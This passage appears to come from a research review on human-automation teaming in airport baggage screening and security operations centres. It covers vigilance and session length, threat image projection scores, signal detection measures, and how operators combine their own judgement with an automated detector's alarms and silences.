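| Screeners | 22 | 19 |
| Average session | 34.7 minutes | 20.8 minutes |
| Average hit rate | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| Share of bags sent for a manual search | 11.3% | 12.0% |
| Average decision time | 3.6 seconds | 3.8 seconds |

None of the differences in hit rate, searches or decision time was statistically significant. Within the longer sessions, the hit rate held steady when screeners had a low or average number of images per minute and fell over time only when they had a high number, which was the case for about 15% of the images. Meuter and Lacherez had found the same pattern in 2016 at an Australian airport, where the hit rate fell during sessions of up to 30 minutes only when screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute.

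Resource theory fits the effect of load better than underload theory, which implies that bored screeners should miss most when there is little to do. But resource theory does not explain why screeners at every load became faster and sent fewer bags for a search as a session went on. Buser prefers a theory that Rubinstein proposed in 2020, in which people save effort by speeding up and saying "threat" less often. The field data cannot confirm this. The system recorded how many bags screeners rejected but not how many of those were harmless, so the researchers could not calculate sensitivity.

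A bigger weakness is that screeners could choose when to stop. If tired screeners left early, the data for later minutes came mainly from people who still felt fresh. Screeners cited tiredness or another personal reason for ending only 129 sessions, and outside causes ended many others, but some early finishes were unexplained. On average, screeners said that continuing became difficult after about 39 minutes and that the best session length was about 32. They reported no more distress than the control group. Buser concludes that regulators could consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes, which seems reasonable for remote rooms with a moderate load. A fixed hour-long session, or an hour at a noisy checkpoint, would need separate testing.

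Bainbridge's limit therefore does not transfer well to screeners. They have to give an answer for every image and regularly find forbidden liquids and other common items, whereas Mackworth's participants mostly sat and waited. The half-hour limit is probably a better guide for people who watch a live camera feed or an automatic process, because their work is closer to Mackworth's clock test. In the field, differences between screeners explained 9.9% of the variation in whether they detected an inserted threat, while time on task, load, time of day and the date together explained 1.8%.

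### Threat image projection

The inserted threats in the field study came from threat image projection (TIP), which most airports use to add stored images of weapons and bombs to the X-rays of real bags. In cabin baggage, the machine places each image at a random position. If the screener does not respond in time, she gets a message that she missed a projected threat. She also gets a message when she finds one or rejects a bag without one.

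Airports use TIP to keep screeners alert and to measure their work. TIP raises the prevalence of threats to about 2–4%, or 1–4% by Buser's account, but laboratory searchers still show a strong low-prevalence effect in that range. Caruso and colleagues found a larger criterion shift when searchers were told after every trial whether they had been right, probably because most of the messages confirmed that there was no target. TIP gives no message when a screener correctly clears an ordinary bag, so it may cause a smaller shift.

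A TIP score is a hit rate, so a screener can raise it by rejecting more bags. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, found that some cabin baggage screeners rejected none of the bags without a projected threat, while one rejected 19%. Airports cannot count all these rejections as false alarms, because some of the bags contain real prohibited items. The problem is easier to solve for checked luggage, because screeners there often work away from the passengers. The system can therefore show them complete stored images of bags, including harmless ones, and record any rejection of a harmless bag as a false alarm.

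Scores also have to be reliable, meaning that a screener who does well on one half of her projected threats should do well on the other half. Researchers express this as a correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Hofer and Schwaninger compared scores from odd and even days for 333 screeners of cabin baggage and found a correlation of 0.19 for one month of data and 0.33 for seven. For 74 screeners of checked luggage, it was 0.70 after one month and 0.94 after 16. The cabin threats were probably too easy. Nearly every screener found nearly all of them, which left little difference between screeners to measure.

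Buser's team later analysed 1.2 million projected threats, shown to 728 cabin screeners over four years, and got better results. About 100 threats per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7. At that airport, where 2.9% of images had a projected threat, a screener would need to inspect about 3,400 bags to see that many. Buser regards 0.7 as good enough for roughly separating stronger screeners from weaker ones, but recommends at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining.

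The team found that reliability grew with the number of threats according to a standard formula. If a certain number of threats gives reliability *r*, then *k* times as many give

*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

Raising reliability from 0.7 to 0.8 therefore takes about 1.7 times as many threats, or roughly 170 instead of 100. Over the four years, the number needed for a reliability of 0.7 also grew, from 92 in the first half-year to 205 in the last, probably because screeners had come to know the images and their scores bunched together near the top. By then, a reliability of 0.8 would have taken about 350 threats, slightly more than the 345 an average screener saw in six months.

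A reliable score could still measure the wrong skill, such as spotting visual flaws in a projected image. Riz à Porta and colleagues judged about a third of TIP images to be unrealistic. To check, Buser's team compared TIP scores with the results of 1,194 covert tests, in which testers tried to carry real weapons or dummy bombs through the checkpoint. Screeners with better TIP scores were also more likely to catch the testers. Overall, screeners caught 79.5% of them on average, a lower rate than for projected threats, so an airport that relied on TIP alone would overestimate its security. One airport's detection rate may also not apply to another, since *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners.

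## Combining a person's judgement with the tool's verdict

A screener who has looked carefully at a bag may still disagree with the tool. She may see nothing wrong with an object the detector has framed in red, or she may worry about a bag it left unmarked. Either judgement could be wrong, so she has to decide how much weight to give each. Psychologists have compared such decisions with the statistical optimum. In most of the experiments below, people with a good tool did better than they had without it, but worse than if they had copied it.

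### Sensitivity and criterion

Researchers can calculate sensitivity (d′) for tools as they do for the watchers in vigilance studies. The explosives detector with a 75% hit rate and a 9% false alarm rate has a d′ of about 2.0. Cazares's hypothetical cargo scanner, with rates of 90% and 5%, has a d′ of about 2.9.

The formula for the criterion adds the same two z values instead of subtracting one from the other:

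c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

A c of 0 means no leaning either way. A positive value means that the person or tool needs more evidence before labelling something a threat, and a negative value means that less evidence is enough. For the watcher in the earlier example who only became more cautious, c rose from 0 to 1.

Both measures assume that each case produces some amount of evidence, such as how suspicious a bag looks. They also assume that the amounts for harmless bags form one bell curve and the amounts for bags with threats form another, of the same width but further up the scale. The distance between the two peaks is d′. The criterion is the point above which the person says "threat", measured from halfway between the peaks. Buser's doubts about d′ in X-ray screening were about the assumption of equal widths.

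### Five ways to combine two judgements

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) calculates how well a person and a tool would do together under different strategies. Suppose the person has a d′ of 1 and the tool a d′ of 3, neither favours one answer over the other, and half of all cases are threats. Working alone, the person would be right 69% of the time and the tool 93%. The table shows what five of the strategies would achieve.

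| Strategy | How the person combines the judgements | Combined d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Averages the strength of both sets of evidence, giving more weight to the more sensitive source | 3.2 |
| Contingent criterion | Requires less evidence after a "yes" from the tool and more after a "no" | 3.0 at best |
| Best decides | Always goes with whichever of the two is more sensitive | 3.0 |
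| Probability matching | In a disagreement, follows the tool as often as the tool is right on average (here, 93% of the time) | 2.8 |
| Coin flip | Settles disagreements at random | 1.8 |

For optimal weighting, the combined d′ is √(d′<sub>person</sub>² + d′<sub>tool</sub>²), which here is √(1 + 9), or about 3.2. (The paper's archived manuscript omits the squares from this formula.) For the coin flip, the combined hit rate is the average of 69% and 93%, or 81%, and the combined false alarm rate is the average of 31% and 7%, or 19%. Those rates give a d′ of about 1.8. Bartlett and McCarley also considered two other strategies. Weighting both sources equally would give a d′ of 2.8 here, and answering "threat" whenever either source indicates one would give 2.4.

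Optimal weighting requires a tool that reports how strong its evidence is. If the tool gives only a yes or no, this person can reach a d′ barely above 3.0 at best, so she might as well copy the tool. A person adds more when she and the tool are about equally good. If both have a d′ of 2, the best combination reaches 2.6 with a yes/no tool and 2.8 with a tool that reports the strength of its evidence.

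These figures also assume that the person and the tool make their mistakes independently. If the same bags mislead both, the person has less to add. In the first example, a correlation of one third between the errors in their evidence would reduce even the optimally weighted result to 3.0, the same as the tool alone. A detector that measures material probably errs on different bags from a screener who looks for shapes. A deep learning system that looks for shapes in the same image may share more of the screener's mistakes.

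### How much evidence should be enough

The contingent criterion strategy is closest to a screener's situation, since she sees either a frame or no frame. To use it, she must know how far to move her criterion, which she could in principle calculate.

Her own evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often she would see it in bags with a threat than in harmless bags. Suppose she notices a wire next to a dense block. If one bomb in ten looks like this and one harmless bag in 500 does too, the likelihood ratio is 50.

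Let *p* be the chance of a threat given the tool's output, before she considers what she has seen herself. The odds of a threat are then *p* / (1 − *p*), and her evidence multiplies them by the likelihood ratio. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, she should say "threat" when the result is greater than 1, which means when

likelihood ratio > (1 − *p*) / *p*.

For the explosives detector at a prevalence of 4.2%, this works out as follows:

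- Without the tool, *p* is 4.2%, and the likelihood ratio has to exceed 23.
- After an alarm, *p* is the PPV of about 27%, and the ratio has to exceed 2.7.
- After silence, *p* is about 1.2%, and the ratio has to exceed 83.

By this reasoning, at a likelihood ratio of 50, the screener should reject the bag if she has no tool or if the tool has framed it, but clear it if the tool has not framed it. In that last case, there is still a 38% chance of a bomb, and nobody would want her to clear the bag, because a miss is much worse than an unnecessary search.

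Unequal costs add one factor to the rule:

likelihood ratio > (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) × (1 − *p*) / *p*

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | No tool | After an alarm | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 23 | 2.7 | 83 |
| 10 times as high | 2.3 | 0.27 | 8.3 |
| 100 times as high | 0.23 | 0.027 | 0.83 |

If the threshold is below 1, the operator should reject some bags even when her own evidence suggests that they are harmless. No other rule has a lower expected cost, but *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* cautions that such standards assume a consistent decision-maker, whereas human operators become less consistent as they tire.

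*Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* converts a threshold into a criterion by dividing the threshold's natural logarithm by the person's d′. A screener with a d′ of 2 who treated a miss and a false alarm as equally bad would catch 69% of the bombs that the detector framed but only 11% of those it missed. If she considered a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm, she would catch nearly all the framed bombs and 86% of the unframed ones. She would also reject 79% of the harmless framed bags and 18% of the harmless unframed ones, which is more than most checkpoints could search.

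Whatever the costs, the threshold after silence should be about 30 times as high as the threshold after an alarm. That ratio depends only on the tool's hit rate *h* and false alarm rate *f*:

[*h* / (1 − *h*)] × [(1 − *f*) / *f*] = 3 × 10.1 ≈ 30

The prevalence of threats and the consequences of errors move both thresholds up or down together, while the tool's quality determines how far apart they should be. An operator who doesn't know the tool's error rates therefore can't calculate how differently to treat framed and unframed bags. She could learn this from experience only if she regularly found out which verdicts were wrong.

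### The blue and orange dots

Bartlett and McCarley tested people under conditions that made this easier. They ran three experiments, with 40, 37 and 36 people recruited at Flinders University in South Australia. Participants imagined they were geologists sorting a fictional mineral into a blue strain and an orange one. Each sample was a square of blue and orange dots in which one colour was slightly more common; each dot had a 52% chance of being that colour.

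Participants judged 100 samples alone and 100 with a tool, after practising both ways. With the tool, they saw its verdict for one second before the sample appeared. The researchers simulated the tool with random numbers to give it a d′ of 3, so its mistakes were unrelated to how hard a sample was to see. Participants were told that the tool was right 93% of the time, and they learned after every sample whether their own answer had been correct, so they knew more about their tool than most operators do at work.

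Participants working alone had hit rates of 82–83% and false alarm rates of 13–14%, with "orange" as the signal. With the tool, their hit rates rose to 89–90% and their false alarm rates fell to 8–10%. Across the three experiments, the tool raised their sensitivity (d′) by 0.54, to about 2.7. The tool alone had a d′ of 3, so most participants would have done better by repeating its answer every time.

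| | Aided d′ (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | 3.7 |
| Contingent criterion with ideal shifts | 3.4 |
| Best decides | 3.0 |
| Probability matching | 2.8 |
| **What participants achieved** | **2.7** |
| Coin flip | 2.4 |

Participants with the tool got about 10 answers in 100 wrong. The tool alone would have got 7 wrong, and an ideal combination of their judgement and the tool's verdict would have got about 3 wrong.

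The loss arose when the person and the tool disagreed. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) divides the accuracy of a person with an AI adviser into cases where both are right, cases where the person rejects bad advice, and cases where the person accepts good advice. At the accuracy rates from the dot experiments, a participant and the tool would both be right on about 78 samples in 100 and both wrong on one. Of the other 21, the tool alone would be right on 15 and the participant alone on six. Participants got about 90 samples right, so they must have settled roughly 12 of the 21 disagreements correctly, whereas always siding with the tool would have settled 15.

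Participants shifted their criterion (c) in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. Their average c was −0.54 after the tool answered "orange" and +0.60 after it answered "blue", while the ideal values were −1.19 and +1.19. They required a likelihood ratio roughly 12 times as high after "blue" as after "orange", but the tool's accuracy justified requiring one nearly 200 times as high.

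### Why people fall short

The results fit two explanations almost equally well. Participants may have shifted their criterion too little on every sample, and so mostly overruled the tool when they felt sure of what they saw. Or they may have ignored the tool on some samples and deferred to it completely on others, however sure they felt. Bartlett and McCarley preferred the first explanation because the second required people's rates of deferring to be spread almost evenly from never to always, which seemed unlikely.

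In *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) later compared the two explanations using a task with numerical readings and two levels of difficulty. A mixture of the two fitted the data best: people sometimes shift their criterion and sometimes defer to the tool. If that is right, teaching people to make larger shifts would solve only part of the problem.

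Lack of information doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. In the first and third dot experiments, the tool gave a number for the strength of its evidence along with the colour, as in "Orange 2.14". In the second, it gave only the colour. With the numbers, participants could have done much better than a yes/no tool allows, but d′ rose by 0.48 and 0.58 with them and by 0.55 without. Participants seem to have ignored them. They couldn't realistically have worked out the ideal weights in their heads, but they could have followed the tool when its number was high and trusted themselves when it was low. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that people wanted to avoid the effort of reading and remembering the number. Bartlett (2018) reports in *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* that displaying the tool's evidence in other ways, such as verbal descriptions or likelihood ratios, did not help either.

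People may also want to do part of the job themselves. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* suggests that operators see themselves and the tool as a team, so they follow some of its advice but also try to contribute. This would explain why participants kept overruling a tool they knew was right 93% of the time. It would also make disuse hard to avoid for anyone whose job is to check the tool, since an operator who never disagrees with it has little reason to be there.

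People can combine judgements better with another person than with a tool. Several of the strategies come from experiments with human pairs, described in *Joint perceptual decision-making*. Two people at separate screens judged which of two brief displays contained a patch with stronger contrast. When they disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint answer. McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, reports that people paired with a tool were substantially less efficient than human pairs. Conversation may account for some of the difference, because it lets each person find out how sure the other is and why.

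The lost accuracy can also be recovered in practice, at least when a computer combines the judgements. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* used a statistical model to weight each judgement by the confidence behind it. In tests that included recognising objects in distorted pictures, adding a person's judgement gave better results than the machines alone. People's judgements therefore held useful information, even if people are poor at deciding when to prefer them to the tool's.

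### Baggage and faces

Later experiments replaced the coloured dots with images closer to those used in security work. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley (2021) asked people to look for a knife in colour X-ray images of passenger bags. The tool was again right 93% of the time and gave its verdict as text. Over three experiments, the researchers varied when the verdict appeared relative to the image, how certain participants could be about what the target looked like, and how common targets were.

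None of these changes made much difference. Participants came closest to the coin-flip strategy, the least efficient of those tested, and were further from the ideal than the people judging dots. Visual search may make the problem worse, because someone who finds no knife may conclude that the tool is wrong when she has just not looked in the right place.

For faces, the underlying experiments come from *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022). The researchers recruited UK adults online and asked them whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Participants judged 84 pairs alone and then 84 pairs with or without a tool's verdict. The researchers based the verdicts on a real face recognition system. It had classified all 168 pairs correctly, so they introduced errors by making the verdicts wrong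 for the pairs that were most difficult for it.

In the first two experiments, the simulated tool was right 97.6% of the time (d′ = 3.96), and the researchers told participants how accurate it was.

| | Participants with the tool | d′ alone | d′ with the tool | Correct answers with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Same" or "different" | 53 | 1.67 | 2.34 | 83% |
| The same, plus a similarity score | 48 | 1.63 | 2.52 | 87% |

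The performance of participants who continued without a tool hardly changed, so practice does not explain the improvement. Both groups with a tool would have reached a d′ of roughly 2.4, close to what they achieved, if they had settled disagreements with the tool by coin flip. In the first experiment, people who were better at matching faces on their own did not gain noticeably more or less from the tool.

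In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024) reanalysed all five of Carragher and Hancock's experiments. The other three used tools that were right 93%, 90% and 55% of the time. The researchers found that people's performance fell closest to the least efficient strategies, as it had with baggage.

In two further face-matching experiments, *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* found that participants who viewed the tool more favourably did better with it, although the average participant's interventions still tended to make the results worse than the tool's own. Trust helped because the tool was more accurate than most of the people using it. The same trust in a poor tool would have led to more mistakes.

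### Better tools, less efficient use

As a tool improves, people perform better with it but use a smaller share of the help it offers, even though they have more reason to follow it.

Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, gave people a tool that was right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The two more accurate versions improved performance, but the 60% version did not. People still came closest to the ideal with the 60% version, because the ideal strategy with a nearly useless tool is to ignore most of its verdicts, which people already tend to do.

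A calculation shows how much more people lose by ignoring a tool as its accuracy rises. For a person with a d′ of 2.2 and a tool that only answers yes or no, the best achievable d′ is still about 2.2 with the 60% tool, but 2.8 with the 85% tool and 3.7 with the 96% tool. Someone who gave all three tools the same small weight would therefore lose almost nothing with the 60% tool but a lot with the 96% tool.

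In *Leaving money on the table*, Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) tested 127 people while varying the tool's reliability and the task's difficulty. People always fell short of the ideal, most of all when the tool was most reliable and when the task was hardest. People should depend more on the tool in both cases, but the researchers conclude that they don't increase their dependence enough.

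A tool can still be most useful on a hard task, even if people waste more of its help there. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* used a different measure, comparing people's performance with and without the tool's information as they sorted shapes into categories. Accurate cues did not make people's decision process more efficient, but they clearly helped on difficult tasks.

An airport that buys a more accurate detector should therefore not expect its screeners' results to improve by as much. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that designers could use probability matching to predict roughly what an operator will achieve with a tool. The baggage and face results were closer to the coin-flip prediction, so probability matching is probably too optimistic for security images.

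### Students, stakes and rare threats

The participants in the dot experiments were mostly young people at a university, with average ages of 21 or 22. The face-matching participants were a broader group, with an average age of 33 in the first experiment's tool condition, and they used the tool just as inefficiently. But neither group did this kind of work for a living. A trained screener has a higher d′ on her own images than a novice, so she has more reason to trust her own judgement. If people waste more of a tool's help when they find a task hard, experts may waste less of it.

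Stakes were low in every experiment. In the third dot experiment, participants gained five points for a correct answer and lost five for a wrong one, but this attempt to raise the stakes made no clear difference. Points that can't be exchanged for anything are a weak incentive, and Bartlett and McCarley acknowledge that stronger incentives or different feedback might work better. Participants also had less than an hour to get used to the tool. Working operators have months, but they rarely find out whether their decisions about alarms were right.

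These experiments differ from security work most in prevalence, or how common targets are. Half of the face pairs were matches, and the two dot colours were about equally common. Boskemper and colleagues varied how common knives were and found similar performance. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* showed targets in half of its images and defends this by arguing that prevalence changes people's criterion (how readily they report a target) but not how well they detect targets. Most research on rare targets supports that, but little of it covers prevalences below 1%.

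A changed criterion can lead to harmful errors even if d′ stays the same. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024) gave people a face recognition system's output in a task where most pairs matched. Their sensitivity was similar whether they saw a similarity score or a final verdict. But with the verdict, they shifted towards answering "match" and accepted more pairs that showed different people, an error that at a border lets someone through on another person's passport.

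Low prevalence also changes how often disuse is a mistake. In the dot experiments, both of the tool's answers were right 93% of the time, so overruling either was usually wrong. At a checkpoint where only about one alarm in 12,000 is real, as in the earlier example, a screener who overrules an alarm will almost always be right about the bag. She should still have a framed bag searched if missing a bomb is more than 12,000 times as bad as an unnecessary search, with that threshold adjusted for what she sees in the image. We can't tell from the experiments whether it is, but they suggest that she will treat framed and unframed bags too much alike, whatever level of caution her employer asks for.

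## Ignored alarms and trusted silence

When threats are rare, most of a security detector's alarms are false, but it is almost always right when it raises no alarm. Researchers therefore study operators' responses to alarms and to silence separately.

### Compliance and reliance

Meyer, who studies how people use warning systems, distinguished compliance from reliance in papers from 2001 and 2004. Compliance means acting on the tool's alarms, and reliance means assuming that a case is safe when the tool raises no alarm. Experimenters usually measure compliance as the share of flagged cases that operators call a threat, and reliance as the share of unflagged cases that they call harmless.

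The same operator can comply too little with a detector's alarms and rely too much on its silence. A screener who has seen hundreds of false frames may start to clear framed bags without much thought, including one that contains a bomb. This is the cry-wolf effect, which Breznitz described in 1983. She has also learned that unframed bags are almost always harmless, so when the detector misses a bomb, she is likely to miss it too and clear the bag, which is an omission error.

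Huegli and colleagues (2022) attribute the cry-wolf effect, in which operators ignore alarms, to frequent false alarms. They say omission errors occur mainly with tools that have high hit rates, because people overlook the few threats these tools miss. Lowering a detector's alarm threshold raises both its false alarm rate and its hit rate, so it could encourage both problems, although the detector would also miss fewer threats.

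Compliance and reliance scores measure how often an operator agrees with the tool, not how much it influences her. Suppose a screener never looks at the tool's frames and rejects one bag in ten at random. Her compliance is 10% and her reliance is 90%, so she appears to distrust the alarms and trust the silence. To measure the tool's influence, researchers need a comparison group that sees the same images without the tool.

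### Automation bias and complacency

Two other terms, automation bias and complacency, describe why an operator might follow a tool too readily. In automation bias, the operator lets the tool's output replace her own weighing of the evidence when she makes a decision. This can lead to omission errors, or to commission errors, in which she acts on a false alarm. In complacency, she checks the evidence too little before deciding because the tool has usually been right, especially when other tasks compete for her attention. In a 2010 review of research on both, Parasuraman and Manzey argued that they overlap, since both depend on where people direct their attention.

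Suppose a tool wrongly labels an alert "benign" and two analysts close it. The first is complacent and never opens the network log. The second reads the log and sees a suspicious connection, but assumes the tool had a good reason for the label, which is automation bias. The SOC's records might show only that both analysts closed the alert.

Researchers who want to tell these apart have to record what people looked at. Eye-tracking can show whether a screener looked at a missed knife, and for how long. CASRA ran an eye-tracking experiment with the newer detectors that highlight guns and knives, to measure how much a correct highlight improves detection, whether screeners do worse when the system misses a threat, and whether they focus less with the system than without it. CASRA announced the experiment before analysing the data, so it doesn't yet help settle the question.

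### A detector that is usually wrong

Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 airport screeners with three simulated explosives detectors. The screeners looked for guns, knives, complete homemade bombs and bare explosives. Screeners learn to recognise a complete bomb by its wires, battery and detonator. Bare explosive has none of these and often looks like a harmless lump of organic material, so it was difficult to spot and screeners needed the detector most for it.

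| Simulated detector | Hit rate | False alarm rate | PPV | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of current equipment | 86% | 20% | 0.3 | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 0.5 | 48% |
| Typical equipment, switched on for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 0.3 | 32% |

The first two detectors have almost the same d′, about 1.9, so the second is in effect the first with a stricter threshold. Screeners complied with the second detector much more often.

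Compliance was close to the PPV in all three cases, but this doesn't show whether the screeners judged the alarms well. Compliance would equal the PPV if a screener rejected every bag with a true alarm and no others, but also if she had only learned how often the detector was right and followed it that often. The alarms that screeners dismissed are stronger evidence of a problem. With the first detector, they ignored about half of the true alarms on bare explosives. Even if they had spotted every bare explosive that the detector missed, they could have found at most 57% of the total, while the detector alone found 86%.

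They followed true alarms more often than false ones, so they were not dismissing alarms at random. They also cleared most of the first detector's false alarms, and so sent about as many harmless bags for search as screeners using the other two detectors. For an airport, this is the benefit of letting screeners judge alarms. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), in which Huegli describes the study, calls searching 20% of all bags impractical.

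When screeners could recognise the target themselves, the detector mattered much less. They found 79–88% of the complete bombs whichever of the three detectors they used, even the one that flagged only 21% of them.

The effect could be stronger at real checkpoints. CASRA estimates that only 1–2% of images there contain explosives, almost all of them simulated, which would lower the first detector's PPV from 30% to about 4–8%. Huegli and his co-authors recommend that when the PPV is below 50%, airports should tell screeners exactly how to respond to an alarm, preferably by sending every bag that triggers one to a second check. This should need no extra staff if about 5% of bags trigger alarms. But the rule would add the most work for detectors with the most false alarms, which are the ones that need it most.

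### Bombs inside electronics

In a 2022 study, Huegli and colleagues made the bombs harder to recognise by building them into electronic devices. Many airports want to let passengers leave laptops in their bags to speed up the queue, and European rules allow this if the explosives detectors are good enough. But a laptop can hide a bomb's components, and the image is more cluttered when the laptop is inside a full bag.

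The researchers recruited 100 professional screeners at one airport and analysed results from 98. They randomly assigned each to one of three conditions:

- devices in separate trays, with no detector
- devices in separate trays, with a detector
- devices inside bags, with a detector

Each screener judged 384 images, of which 16 contained a bomb, 16 a gun and 16 a knife. The weapons were all built into laptops or other electrical items, such as water kettles. The detector drew a frame in 12 of the 16 bomb images and in 34 harmless ones. The researchers told screeners the detector's error rates and gave them feedback during 56 practice images, but gave none during the test.

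| | Devices in trays, with detector | Devices in bags, with detector |
|---|---|---|
| Framed bombs that screeners cleared | 42% | 54% |
| False alarms that screeners cleared | 87% | 92% |
| Unframed bombs that screeners cleared | 60% | 82% |
| Unframed harmless images that screeners cleared | 91% | 97% |
| Bombs found overall (calculated from the rows above) | 54% | 39% |
| Bombs framed by the detector | 75% | 75% |

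The detector did help with devices in trays, where screeners who had it found more bombs than those who didn't. But in both conditions they found far fewer bombs than the detector had marked. Screeners spotted guns and knives, which the detector was not designed to find, more easily than bombs.

Huegli and colleagues attribute the results to task difficulty. A screener who can't recognise the bomb inside the frame can't tell a true alarm from the many false ones, so she dismisses it. If the detector misses a bomb she can't recognise, she has no reason to doubt the lack of an alarm.

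The figures also fit a simpler explanation, that the cluttered bags made screeners less willing to call something a threat but hardly changed how well they could tell threats from harmless items. In the first four rows of the table, screeners answered "OK" more often with bags than with trays. Their sensitivity (d′) after an alarm works out at about 1.3 in both conditions. After silence, it was 1.1 with trays and 1.0 with bags. However, the difference in how they treated false alarms was not statistically significant, so sensitivity may have fallen more than these figures suggest.

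It is less clear how many bombs screeners missed because they trusted the detector. Huegli and colleagues say that screeners relied on it too much when it raised no alarm. But each screener saw only four unframed bombs, and those four may have been unusually hard to see. Screeners without a detector also missed more than 46% of the bombs in trays. No group without a detector searched devices inside bags, so the 82% could mostly reflect bombs that screeners would have missed even without one.

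Complacency does not explain the results well. Screeners who had stopped checking would have treated true and false alarms alike, but these screeners dismissed far more of the false ones. They also rejected images with unframed bombs more often than harmless unframed images. Among the 59 screeners who completed a questionnaire about their trust in the detector, trust did not significantly correlate with compliance or reliance.

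Huegli and colleagues conclude that passengers can leave electronics in their bags, but that screeners should send every alarmed bag to a second check instead of judging the alarm themselves. They should also keep looking for bombs in the unframed bags. The table shows roughly what this rule would achieve if searches found every bomb and screeners judged unframed images as before.

| | Devices in trays | Devices in bags |
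|---|---|---|
| Bombs found: screeners judge alarms | 54% | 39% |
| Bombs found: every alarm leads to a search | 85% | 80% |
| Harmless items searched: screeners judge alarms | 9% | 4% |
| Harmless items searched: every alarm leads to a search | 18% | 13% |

With devices in bags, the rule would double detection at the cost of searching about nine more harmless bags in every 100.

### Bombs that screeners can recognise

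The 2025 study by Huegli and colleagues used a detector with the same 75% hit rate, but the bombs were ordinary ones with visible parts. Screeners found 90–93% of them, so they must have found at least 60% of those the detector missed. The detector's alarms were also right more often (60% of the time, compared with 26% in 2022), so the difficulty of spotting the bombs may not explain all of the large difference in results between the studies.

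This study also revealed an error that compliance and reliance scores can't measure. Sometimes the detector framed a harmless object in a bag that had a knife or gun somewhere else. The researchers call this a miscue. They divided 99 screeners into three groups: one got only ordinary false alarms, one got only miscues and one got an equal mixture. The two groups that got miscues missed more knives, by about eight percentage points. The effect on guns, which are larger and easier to recognise, was weaker.

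Screeners usually realised the framed object was not a bomb. They may then have stopped searching, or the bright frame may have drawn their attention away from the rest of the image, although they didn't answer any faster. A screener can therefore correctly dismiss an alarm and still let a weapon through. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 34* (2025) recommends telling screeners to inspect the whole image after an alarm. The study itself goes further and again recommends a second check for every bag that sets off an alarm, which would also give staff a chance to find the knife.

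### Analysts and automated triage

Evidence about SOC analysts is thinner and relies more on their own accounts than on observations of their behavior. Tilbury and Flowerday (2024) reviewed 48 articles in *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers* and warn that growing automation makes analysts over-reliant, so they stop looking for information that might confirm or contradict a tool. They recommend that tools show their reliability over time, their confidence in each recommendation and the options they rejected. In *The Rationality of Automation Bias in Security Operation Centers* (2024), they add that SOCs should regularly assess their tools' performance.

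*Humans and Automation* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2024) also connects automation bias and complacency with analysts' reports of missing, ignoring and failing to act on critical alerts. This combines two problems, failing to respond to a tool's warnings and trusting a tool too much. An analyst who ignores a critical alert is not deferring to the tool that raised it. She may be behaving like a screener who has seen too many false frames, or she may have too many alerts to read. She would be deferring to a tool if she skipped the alert because another program had ranked it as unimportant.

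For *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers* (2025), Tilbury and Flowerday surveyed 720 analysts about how they would like to divide work with automated tools at two stages of responding to an incident. The analysts preferred each task to be done entirely by people or entirely by machine, rather than shared. Organisations that want an analyst to check each automated decision are therefore asking for the arrangement analysts like least. Their preference may be sensible, since the checker must answer for a decision she did not make and often cannot retrace. But the survey measured what analysts want, and people who dislike checking a tool might still do it well.

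In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) observed participants sorting simulated alerts with an AI tool whose recommendations varied in quality. Some gradually accepted more of its advice, decided faster and described their later decisions as "obvious". Others met misleading advice early on and kept checking and overruling the tool even after it improved. Participants were also more likely to accept advice worded assertively than advice with qualifications, whatever the quality of the alert.

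If this is right, the same tool can produce both overuse and disuse, depending on a person's first hour with it. But the experiment supports this only tentatively. Not all participants were professional analysts, and according to the paper, everyone saw the same alerts in the same order with the same tool behaviour, so it is hard to see how only some of them could have met early errors.

### Too little use or too much

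The experiments with dots, knives and faces found that people rely too little on good tools. Tilbury and Flowerday, like much of the research on automation bias, worry that people rely on tools too much. Part of the disagreement comes from whether researchers count correct alarms that operators overrule or threats that the tool misses and operators then let through. A screener who is reluctant to call anything a threat will make both errors.

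The 2022 figures suggest that this happened with the bombs in electronics. A screener with that detector should, by the reasoning in the previous section, require about 30 times as much evidence of a bomb after silence as after an alarm. A rough calculation from the screeners' answers gives a ratio of only about 1.3 with trays and 1.5 with bags. By that standard, they relied too little on both the detector's silence and its alarms, even though they missed most of the bombs it failed to frame. A better explanation for those misses is that the bombs were hard to see and the screeners required too much evidence for such a dangerous target. Telling them to trust the detector less would probably have made them dismiss more true alarms, and telling them to trust it more would not have helped them find the bombs it missed.

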